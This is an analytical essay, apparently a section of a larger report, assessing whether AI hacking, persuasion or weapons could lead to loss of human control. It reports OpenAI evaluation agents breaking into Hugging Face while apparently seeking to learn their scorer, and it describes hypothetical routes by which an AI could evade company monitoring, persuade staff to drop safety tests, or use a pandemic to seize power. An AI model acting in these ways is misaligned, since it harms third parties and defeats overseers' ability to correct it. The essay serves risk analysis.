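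Amodei's warning was conditional on a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked the company Hugging Face in July, but more capable, and on AI continuing to advance at an accelerating rate. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to increase if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The summary line of *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) includes the claim that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", but not these conditions.

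Even if Amodei is right, a botnet that people could eventually clean up would be what Stix and colleagues call a bounded loss of control, not a permanent one. The claim that the botnet would be "persistent" is therefore crucial, but Amodei does not explain what would prevent a clean-up.

Amodei knows more than most people about what unreleased models can do. But he was arguing for slower AI development and gave no calculation for the 6 to 12 months, so it makes sense to treat his warning as an informed worry and look for evidence elsewhere.

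### The UK government's hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests their hacking ability on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026.

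AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months building it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

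| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to passing every attempt in about four months. Twelve successes are clearly more than luck, but they don't prove perfect reliability, since a model that failed 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all twelve runs. The models had only a goal, and AISI watched them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen on earlier ranges.

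The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No human defenders were watching, and AISI had switched off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A setup error by AISI also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence about what a model can do once partly inside a network than about whether it can get in.

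AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with cyberattacks. This matters a lot for judging what criminals could do with the public versions, but less for loss of control, because a misaligned system might be running without those safeguards inside the company that developed it, or might ignore them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the range. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations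 on their own.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI first found that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

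Small differences in doubling time greatly change how fast task length grows. It grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. Going from tasks that take an expert one working day to tasks that take a working month of 20 days requires 4.3 doublings, which would take almost three years at the slower rate and about 22 months at the faster one.

At the faster rate, Amodei's period of 6 to 12 months allows for 2.3-fold to 5.3-fold growth. His warning therefore fits this trend only if the July swarm was already fairly close to being able to take over the internet, or if progress is now well ahead of the trend. Progress may well be ahead of it, since The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. But nobody knows how long a task "take over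 the internet" is, and a measure of single tasks does not capture a swarm's ability to divide work among many agents.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability levels at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. "Critical" is the highest. In the April 2025 version of the policy, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

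- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level in September 2026. It now puts GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The AISI results broadly fit the second condition, because the models received a goal and worked out the rest themselves, though only in a simulation.

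Both conditions are about breaking into systems. A model could meet them without being able to stay hidden, copy itself or run anything it had captured. Reaching Critical therefore means that a model largely has one of the abilities it would need to get beyond human control by hacking, but not necessarily the others.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked for this attack, unlike those in the AISI tests.

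METR published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, described the agents as in effect a "fanatically devoted collective". He said they attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He added that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

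This is much stronger evidence about loss of control than a test score, because capability, propensity and opportunity were present together, though on a small scale. It also shows that a group of agents can coordinate without being told to, which makes Amodei's idea of a swarm less speculative.

The motive weakens the comparison, however. An agent that wants to know how it will be graded has no obvious reason to keep a botnet running after the evaluation ends. Amodei's warning assumes a similar level of misalignment, so he needs to explain why a more capable swarm would want to keep what it took. One possible explanation is that a swarm that cared enough about its score might try to control the scorer permanently and stop people from correcting it. The July attack doesn't show that agents would go that far, but it gives little reassurance that they would stop at a reasonable point.

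### Why break-ins might not lead to loss of control

Several obstacles lie between breaking into many computers and permanently escaping human control. Each one has a plausible reply.

**Defenders have the same tools.** An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. In their July 2026 research priorities, Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of real-world flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders also have advantages that an intruder lacks, such as backups, physical access and the freedom to test their own systems openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI.

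If software has a limited number of serious flaws, this contest could eventually favour defence. Until then, the danger is that attackers could exploit flaws before they are repaired. Finding a flaw may take a few hours, but every organisation that uses the software then has to install the repair, and some old equipment cannot be repaired at all. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days. It also expects models with openly available weights to reach the same level of hacking ability during 2027, after which any number of attackers could use them.

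Defenders face a further problem if the attacker is a misaligned AI rather than a criminal, because the best defensive system may be another copy of the same model. The agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated with one another in large numbers, so a copy guarding a network might not resist a copy attacking it. Defenders might have to rely on a different model, perhaps a weaker one, that was trained differently.

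**People can disconnect compromised machines.** This is the simplest defence, and it works against any program that cannot stop someone from unplugging a cable. To avoid being disconnected, an AI would need to stay hidden, which gets harder as it breaks into more systems. If each break-in had a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation, the chance of remaining secret would be 37% after 100 break-ins and less than 1% after 500. An attempt to take over the whole internet would almost certainly be discovered.

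But discovery helps only if people can act on it. They would have to work out which machines were compromised while the attacker was breaking into more, including ones they had just cleaned. Disconnecting everything would solve that problem, but it would also stop payments, deliveries and much else. Haigh similarly said that defenders could detect the attacks that the newest models could carry out, but that detection is useful only if they react in time.

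**Frontier models need scarce hardware.** Most computers on the internet could not run a leading AI model. If a model's weights occupy one terabyte, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 2% of them, so a single copy would have to be spread over more than 60 laptops. The laptops would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every word the model produced, which would be extremely slow. A model like this needs specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners can cut the power.

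However, a few copies of the model on good hardware could direct a botnet of millions of simple programs on ordinary computers, much as human criminals do now. At the median cost of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, $1 million in stolen money would pay for almost 6,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. The hardware objection therefore does not rule out a very large attack, but it does mean that the attack would depend on a small number of places, which people could try to find and shut down. An AI could protect itself by hiding its activity among ordinary customers' work in many data centres, but that would require the skills of autonomous replication as well as hacking.

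**Much essential equipment has a manual fallback.** Operators can often open valves, throw switches and keep records by hand, so an attack on the control software would cause delay and expense without giving the attacker control of the equipment. This protection is uneven, and it weakens as companies cut staff and replace older equipment with systems that only computers can run. Manual work is also slow, so although a hospital can keep paper records for a week, a bank could hardly process its payments by hand.

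### What a large attack did in practice

The NotPetya malware, which the US and UK governments attributed to the Russian military, started in Ukraine in June 2017 and spread around the world within hours, making the computers it reached unusable. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 *Wired* article, *The Untold Story of NotPetya*.

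The shipping company Maersk was among the worst affected. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Meanwhile, staff did much of the work by hand, and the volume of goods fell by only about 20%. The company estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. At the Chernobyl nuclear site, workers measured radiation with hand-held instruments after the automatic monitoring went down.

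NotPetya quickly caused enormous damage, but it did not put anyone in control of world shipping. Maersk recovered in days or weeks rather than years because it still had its ships, its staff and suppliers who could sell it new computers. The attack Amodei had in mind would do at least twenty times as much damage, but even that would not by itself give an AI the ability to govern or run an economy.

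This case offers only limited reassurance. Maersk could rebuild partly because one copy of a vital directory had survived in its Ghana office, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the malware could reach it. NotPetya was also a fixed program, so it could not monitor the engineers repairing the network, change its approach or attack their backups. And it revealed itself immediately by destroying data, whereas a system seeking lasting control would have good reason to wait.

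More recent attacks fit the same pattern of disruption without control. In November 2026, an attack disrupted some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, but benefit and pension payments continued as normal. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though investigators had not finished their work.

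The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The flaws that attackers exploited were not new, and the tools did not give them abilities that ordinary attackers lack, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers were presumably people using AI for their own purposes, so the attacks are weak evidence of what a misaligned system would try to do, but they suggest that it would find plenty of easy targets. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, and many organisations still lacked basic protection.

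### Where hacking could be the last missing capability

An AI that tried to seize the internet openly would face the greatest obstacles. It would have to fight defenders everywhere, find hardware and survive attempts to disconnect it, so hacking would be only one of several abilities it needed. Hacking alone would be enough only if the AI could quickly use its access to gain the other abilities, or if people were unable to organise a response.

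An AI that stays on its developer's computers would face fewer obstacles. It would already have the specialised chips, and the company would have a commercial reason to keep them running. Manual fallback would be irrelevant because the AI would not be trying to control a power grid. It would need to defeat one company's monitoring, and could then influence the training of its successors, as described in the case for automated AI research. If AI systems were already doing most of that research, the ability to defeat the monitoring undetected could be the last capability needed for loss of control.

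Going unnoticed would be hard, because a developer controls the building, the network and the records, and can keep some monitoring on separate machines that the model cannot reach. The agents in the July attack left investigators tens of thousands of messages. They may not have been trying to hide, so this is weak evidence about what a more careful system could do. This route depends much more on staying hidden for months from people who are looking for the model than on breaking into another company's network in fifteen hours. Neither the AISI tests nor OpenAI's Critical level measures the ability to stay hidden for that long.

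## Could superhuman persuasion be enough?

An AI that tried to stay hidden inside its developer's systems would have to evade the people who monitor it or win them over. If it were persuasive enough, people who trusted it could provide the passwords, money and authority it lacked, and it would not need to break into anything.

How persuasive it would have to be depends on the target:

- **The mass public.** The AI would have to move a very large number of people slightly, for example to defeat a law that restricted it, while other people campaigned for the law.
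- **A political or military leader who acts as its proxy.** It would have to guide one person's decisions for years and help that person defeat rivals.
- **Staff or executives of an AI company.** One decision might be enough, such as granting a permission or ignoring a warning. But these people know more than almost anyone about how AI systems can deceive, and colleagues may review what they decide.

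### Why persuasion might be decisive

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers what might happen if AI made people much better at persuading one another. Campaigns could use AI to test and target propaganda, and believers could use it to strengthen their own commitment to an ideology. The damage to public reasoning could be enough to bring about the point of no return, even if the tools had no goals of their own.

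Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation and did not expect AI propaganda to drive the world insane. He thought that persuasion tools would probably improve slowly, that defences would improve too, and that collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively. A moderate decline could delay a law or a treaty, but AI would still need some other capability to get beyond human control. On this account, persuasion mainly reduces the time people have to deal with the other capabilities.

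*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a superintelligent AI should be able to take over a country through a human proxy, since Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all took over countries. The essay answers a claim by the author's friend that power is like an efficient market, where people notice new ways of gaining influence and push back, so nobody can exploit them for long. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build infrastructure and weapons, and an AI that guided a dictator could get him to order whatever it needed.

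An obvious objection is that these men were lucky. Most people with such ambitions fail, and Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. One answer is that an AI could also wait for a crisis, and could back many proxies at once and concentrate on those who made progress. If each proxy had an independent 1% chance of taking power, 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The chances would not be independent, though, because exposing one proxy would make people suspicious of the others.

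The author also points to people who already act on behalf of chatbots. In what the author calls "AI psychosis", some users have wrecked their lives for a chatbot persona and gained nothing except a feeling of being important. The author concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. An AI also cannot choose who is susceptible. If one user in a million were this easy to sway, a chatbot with a billion users would have a thousand followers, but probably very few of them would be generals or security engineers. One commenter's personal impression was that the engineers and security experts most useful to an AI are unusually resistant to becoming attached to one.

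The leaders of AI companies would probably be a superhumanly persuasive AI's first and most obvious targets. These companies' models write code that other companies run, and almost a billion people talk to their chatbots. With a company leader's support, an AI could therefore spread spyware widely through that code and look for more recruits among the chatbot users. This would require far fewer converts than a political movement.

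### How persuasive AI is now

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Experiments now support a limited version of his prediction.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement, had a text conversation with a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

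Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 percentage points in persuasion. At that rate, a ten-point gain would take about two million times as much computing power. Training methods made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. Instructions also mattered, as models moved people by 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence, but by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could.

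Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the idea that an AI would succeed by finding each person's weak spot. But the models had only a few facts and a short statement of the person's views, and an assistant someone has used for years would know far more.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by training a second model to pick its most convincing replies. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not stop people from getting persuasive AI. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

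These experiments did not compare AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three used a similar design with ten British policy issues, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. To give the human debaters a fair chance, the researchers let them choose the issues, gave them about eight hours of paid preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

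| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The best individual debater was still about four points behind the AI.

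Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very poor at noticing inaccurate ones. The AI was superhuman at producing arguments, but there is no sign that it understood people better than a good debater does. Its advantage would probably shrink with a busy executive who reads only short summaries.

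In the fourth experiment, the AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. So the AI's advantage extends to behaviour, at least when it costs people very little.

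The effects faded a great deal. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

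### From changed opinions to lasting control

These experiments measured stated opinions and tiny donations after single conversations. The participants had volunteered, risked nothing and had no particular reason to be suspicious. A takeover would require people to keep acting for the AI for months or years, often against their own interests, while others warned them about it. Nobody has tested whether AI can persuade people to do that, and doing so would be hard for ethical reasons.

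Even the lasting effect would be small across the whole public. If one person in ten had a single conversation that left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, the average shift across the population would be 0.19 points. That might matter in a very close vote but would not give anyone control of a country. However, people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. If the effect accumulated, these experiments would greatly understate what a popular chatbot could do.

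With a political leader, the AI would have far more time for each person, but it would have to do much more than change an opinion. *levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuasive ability from below human level up to complete control of someone's behaviour. It considers anything beyond matching the most persuasive people in history, while addressing huge numbers of people individually, unlikely. Even those people may owe much of their success to their circumstances. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian royal family partly because they believed he could heal their sick son, and people who saw through him murdered him. Dictators also had armed followers, jobs to hand out and widespread propaganda posters.

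The historical argument is also incomplete because it shows only that a person can take over a state, while an AI would also have to control that person afterwards. A dictator has his own aims and could switch to a competitor's AI if the advice stopped serving those aims. An AI could keep its influence more reliably by giving very good advice until the leader could not manage without it. *Levels of superpersuasion* notes that an AI that ran a government or company better than people could would gain a lot of power without exceptional skill in persuasion. Gaining power this way would be closer to gradual delegation than to a takeover.

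Inside an AI company, the required change in behaviour could be much smaller. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a UK government test in July 2026 in which an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but human vigilance stopped it. Levy and colleagues also surveyed eight researchers, who differed widely in how they ranked the risks from AI persuading company staff.

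An AI that openly tried to recruit employees would risk being reported each time it failed. Suppose each person it approached had a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 10% chance of reporting it. Its chance of recruiting someone before being reported would be only 9%. If it became five times as persuasive and the risk of a report stayed the same, that chance would rise to 33%. Persuasive skill helps, but so would anything that made people less likely to report a failed attempt.

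A more careful AI would never ask for anything suspicious. It might advise an engineer to drop a safety test, arguing that the results were too noisy. An honest system could give the same advice, so an engineer who disagreed would have nothing to report, and the AI could try again later with a different argument. This requires ordinary persuasive skill and a great deal of trust, which AI systems gain whenever their advice turns out to be right. The main obstacle is checking by someone who has not read the AI's explanations.

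### Would people resist?

People adapt, which is one reason to doubt that superhuman persuasion would be enough. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), nearly 2,000 people talked to chatbots over a month. They initially found chatbots that sought a relationship with them more engaging and likeable, but this advantage shrank with each session. Excessive warmth also put people off. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people's sense of closeness to an AI depended more on sustained exposure than on personalisation. Long use may therefore build attachment even though a friendly manner becomes less appealing. Neither result shows how much people would do for an AI they felt close to.

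People also resist some tactics more than others. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other people and spreading doubt were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, but they suggest that people's defences work best against pressure they can recognise. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much, since researchers have not found that such labels make messages less persuasive, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

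Rivals would use persuasion too. In the experiments nobody argued the other side, but in an election both parties could use equally good AI and largely cancel out each other's influence. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expected that if AI gave everyone similar persuasive ability, more people would compete for power, spreading it more evenly.

Competition is a defence only if the rivals' AI systems are independent. If both parties rented the same model and it subtly favoured weak regulation of AI, competing would not remove the bias. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar problem caused by humans, in which AI companies gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Competition also helps little with a technical decision inside a company, where perhaps three people understand the question and all of them consult the same AI.

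Another commenter on the essay suspected that superhuman persuasion would arrive long after superhuman mathematics. Persuading others has long helped people survive and reproduce, so evolution has probably made humans good at it, whereas there was little selection pressure for mathematical ability. Evolution has probably also made people resistant to persuasion, since those who believed every stranger would have done badly.

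*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to that scenario, gives a reason to think humans are not near the limit of persuasion. If no one could run faster than 15 miles per hour, many good athletes would be bunched together at that speed. Instead, a few exceptional runners are far ahead of everyone else, which suggests that they have not reached a natural limit. The author thinks the same is true of charisma.

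The comparison with running is imperfect because persuasion, unlike a runner's speed, depends partly on another person. Even a perfect speaker may soon reach the limit of how far a listener is willing to move. The 2026 experiments show that it is possible to be somewhat more persuasive than the best human debaters, at least in text, where an AI can write faster than any person. They don't show that an AI could also surpass people at winning someone's loyalty.

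Slow feedback is no longer a serious obstacle to training AI to persuade people in short conversations, although the commenter who raised evolution also thought it would make AI learn persuasion slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the model that picked convincing replies on 56,283 conversations in which they could measure changes of opinion within minutes. The model chose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn and increased the persuasiveness of open models by 2.3 points. The gain for leading commercial models averaged only 0.6 points.

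Feedback on loyalty is much slower, because a system would have to wait ten months to learn whether a belief had lasted that long. Rewarding quick changes of opinion could also train the system in the wrong skill, since only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained in the 2026 follow-up. Another commenter suggested that an AI could test arguments on a simulation of a person. This would avoid the delay, but only if the simulation could predict how a particular executive would behave over many months, including after talking to sceptical colleagues.

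### What could a persuasive AI do while it still needed people?

Suppose an AI won enormous influence but still needed human workers to run power stations and factories. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what it would do with its power, and how the outcome would differ from a company chief imposing a set of values on everyone. Someone replied that the AI would convince people that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could run civilisation, and then take over. They added that, until then, events would look much the same as if alignment really had been solved.

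If that is right, people would have no obvious moment to resist. The AI would not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests, because companies already want robots and governments want economic growth. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* expects superintelligent systems to get money, government support and factories, partly because persuasion and politics are skills that AI can learn. Superhuman persuasion would speed up this process, but *My Takeaways* argues that the scenario would change little if such persuasion turned out to be impossible, because investors would still want to profit from the AI and governments would still fear falling behind China.

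A ruler can also need people without being under their control. Stalin could not have built an atomic bomb by himself, and every dictator depends on soldiers, farmers and engineers. They could bring him down if they all stopped work together, but that does not help them much if each is afraid to act alone or believes the others are loyal. An AI with enough committed supporters could be beyond human control in the same way, long before it had robots.

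The AI's position would be weaker than a dictator's in one respect, because the fairly small group of people who run its data centres could shut it down if they changed their minds. It would have to keep those people on its side until it had built the robots. *AI 2027* imagines industry being converted in about a year, which even *My Takeaways From AI 2027* finds hard to believe. Given how quickly the measured effects of persuasion faded, keeping people's support for several years may be harder than winning it. But the AI would be talking to them every day, and each new robot would reduce the number of people it had to convince.

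## Would the ability to design weapons be decisive?

An AI with a powerful enough weapon might not have to keep anyone's support. It could threaten the people who run its data centres, or kill everyone who might resist. Arguments about takeover give weapons three different uses:

- **Killing or disabling most people.** The AI removes its opponents, usually with a disease.
- **Coercing governments.** The AI shows that it can do terrible damage and demands obedience.
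- **Winning a military contest.** The AI defeats the armed forces that could stop it.

Threatening people with a weapon works only if they know about it, whereas a disease would be most dangerous if nobody noticed it until it was too late.

Much of the public debate is about humans weaponising AI, which is a separate danger from humans losing control of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes the two. A terrorist who made a biological weapon with AI's help could kill millions of people while the AI remained under its developer's control. Most of the evidence about AI and weapons concerns this kind of misuse, so it bears only indirectly on takeover.

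### Why killing people is not the same as controlling them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that both sides can lose a conflict, since the AI would soon stop working if everyone died tomorrow.

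People run the power plants and make and install replacement parts for the grid. AI chips last about five to seven years, and their supply chain is among the most complicated ever created. Each stage depends on a few companies, whose engineers learned much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience.

A capable AI might work out how to do all this itself. But it could not be sure of its skills without testing them, and people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It might instead force or persuade the necessary workers to carry on, but they live in many countries and work for many organisations. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay objected that it overstates such difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. For example, an AI with a selective weapon could spare the workers it needed.

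An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this, but points out that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. The argument therefore shows that killing everyone would be a mistake for most power-seeking systems, but not that none would do it, because a system could overestimate its ability to manage alone.

Once AI is self-sufficient, it could use a deadly weapon without destroying itself. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines all humans dying of a plague one day while the AI systems carry on. If AI could design the weapon before it became self-sufficient, self-sufficiency would be the last capability needed for humans to lose control in this way.

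### A pandemic that makes people depend on AI

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tell a story that gets around this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Its second part imagines how this might happen with an AI named Sable. The stages below come from The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* and a study guide, SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

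1. After exploring many ways to gain power, Sable releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of kinds of cancer.
2. People turn to AI for treatment. They devote every advanced chip in the world to Sable-mini, which can propose an individual cure after studying a patient's genome for an hour.
3. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. The dead include a disproportionate number of AI researchers, who caught the virus at a conference. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation.
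4. A year later, the cancers return. Factories begin making humanoid robots to replace the workers who have died.

The virus's main strategic effect is on the nine in ten people it initially leaves alive. At an hour per patient, one copy of Sable-mini running nonstop could treat fewer than 9,000 people a year. Treating a billion people in a year would take about 114,000 copies, so people would have an urgent reason to give Sable all the computing power they could find. They also build its robots, so Sable never has to survive a sudden loss of human labour.

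Sable needs much more than a weapon for this. It has to predict how the virus will behave in billions of people, keep anyone from tracing the outbreak to an AI, win enough trust to become the world's doctor, and wait for the robots. If a plan had five such steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it would work only about a third of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares also give Sable some abilities that make secrecy easier. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions one that leading models lacked: reasoning in raw numbers instead of words people could read.

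Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict this particular course of events. They argue that the smartest entity around would have many ways to win, including some that no human has thought of. Because their general claim does not depend on any single story, the low odds of one are a weak objection to it. But the claim is also hard to test for the same reason, and it gives no special importance to weapons. On the book's website, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they describe the most likely outcome as an AI using up the Earth's resources for some goal of its own and wiping out humanity as a side effect. In that case, the AI might never need to use weapons against people.

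### The dispute over molecular machines

Yudkowsky's earlier argument relied more heavily on a specific technology. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes the argument as depending largely on molecular manufacturing, in which microscopic robots copy themselves and build things with atomic precision. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI gets commercial laboratories to make the first components, which then build more advanced machines.

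If this worked, the ability to design weapons would be almost enough on its own. The same machines could kill people and do the work those people had done, so the AI would not need to prepare a replacement workforce in advance. It would need human help only at the start, from people who did not know what they were making.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea of molecular manufacturing in the 1980s and set out its physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). His best-known critic, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, argued in a 2001 *Scientific American* article that a machine could not place atoms one by one, for two reasons. The machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so there would not be room for all the fingers needed to control a reaction, and an atom would often stick to the finger that held it.

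Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecules reliably. In their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley replied that cells' machinery works in water, and that this severely limits what it can make. Drexler had in mind machines that worked without water, but Smalley thought they would require a chemistry nobody had found.

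*A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by a committee of the US National Research Council, found that scientists could do the theoretical calculations for molecular manufacturing but could not reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient it would eventually be. Self-copying molecular machines can exist, since bacteria are an example, but that does not prove that anyone can build the much more versatile kind that Yudkowsky's argument requires.

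Even if molecular assemblers are physically possible, a designer might need years of experiments to find designs that work. An AI would then need laboratories, staff or robots, and a way to hide a large research programme. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if a superintelligent system could replace most of these experiments with calculation. The dispute between Drexler and Smalley does not settle whether it could, because neither addressed how much experimenting such a system could avoid.

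### Takeover with ordinary technology

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, responded to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that before any AI could decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have been able to kill people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. Exotic weapons would then either arrive too late to be what first made loss of control possible, or arrive when people had much better technology of their own.

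*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a more ordinary route to loss of control. AI systems that seek influence spread through companies, governments and armies because they are useful. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster strains society, many of the systems fail or stop cooperating at once, and people cannot recover. The systems don't need to invent a weapon, because people have already given them important jobs.

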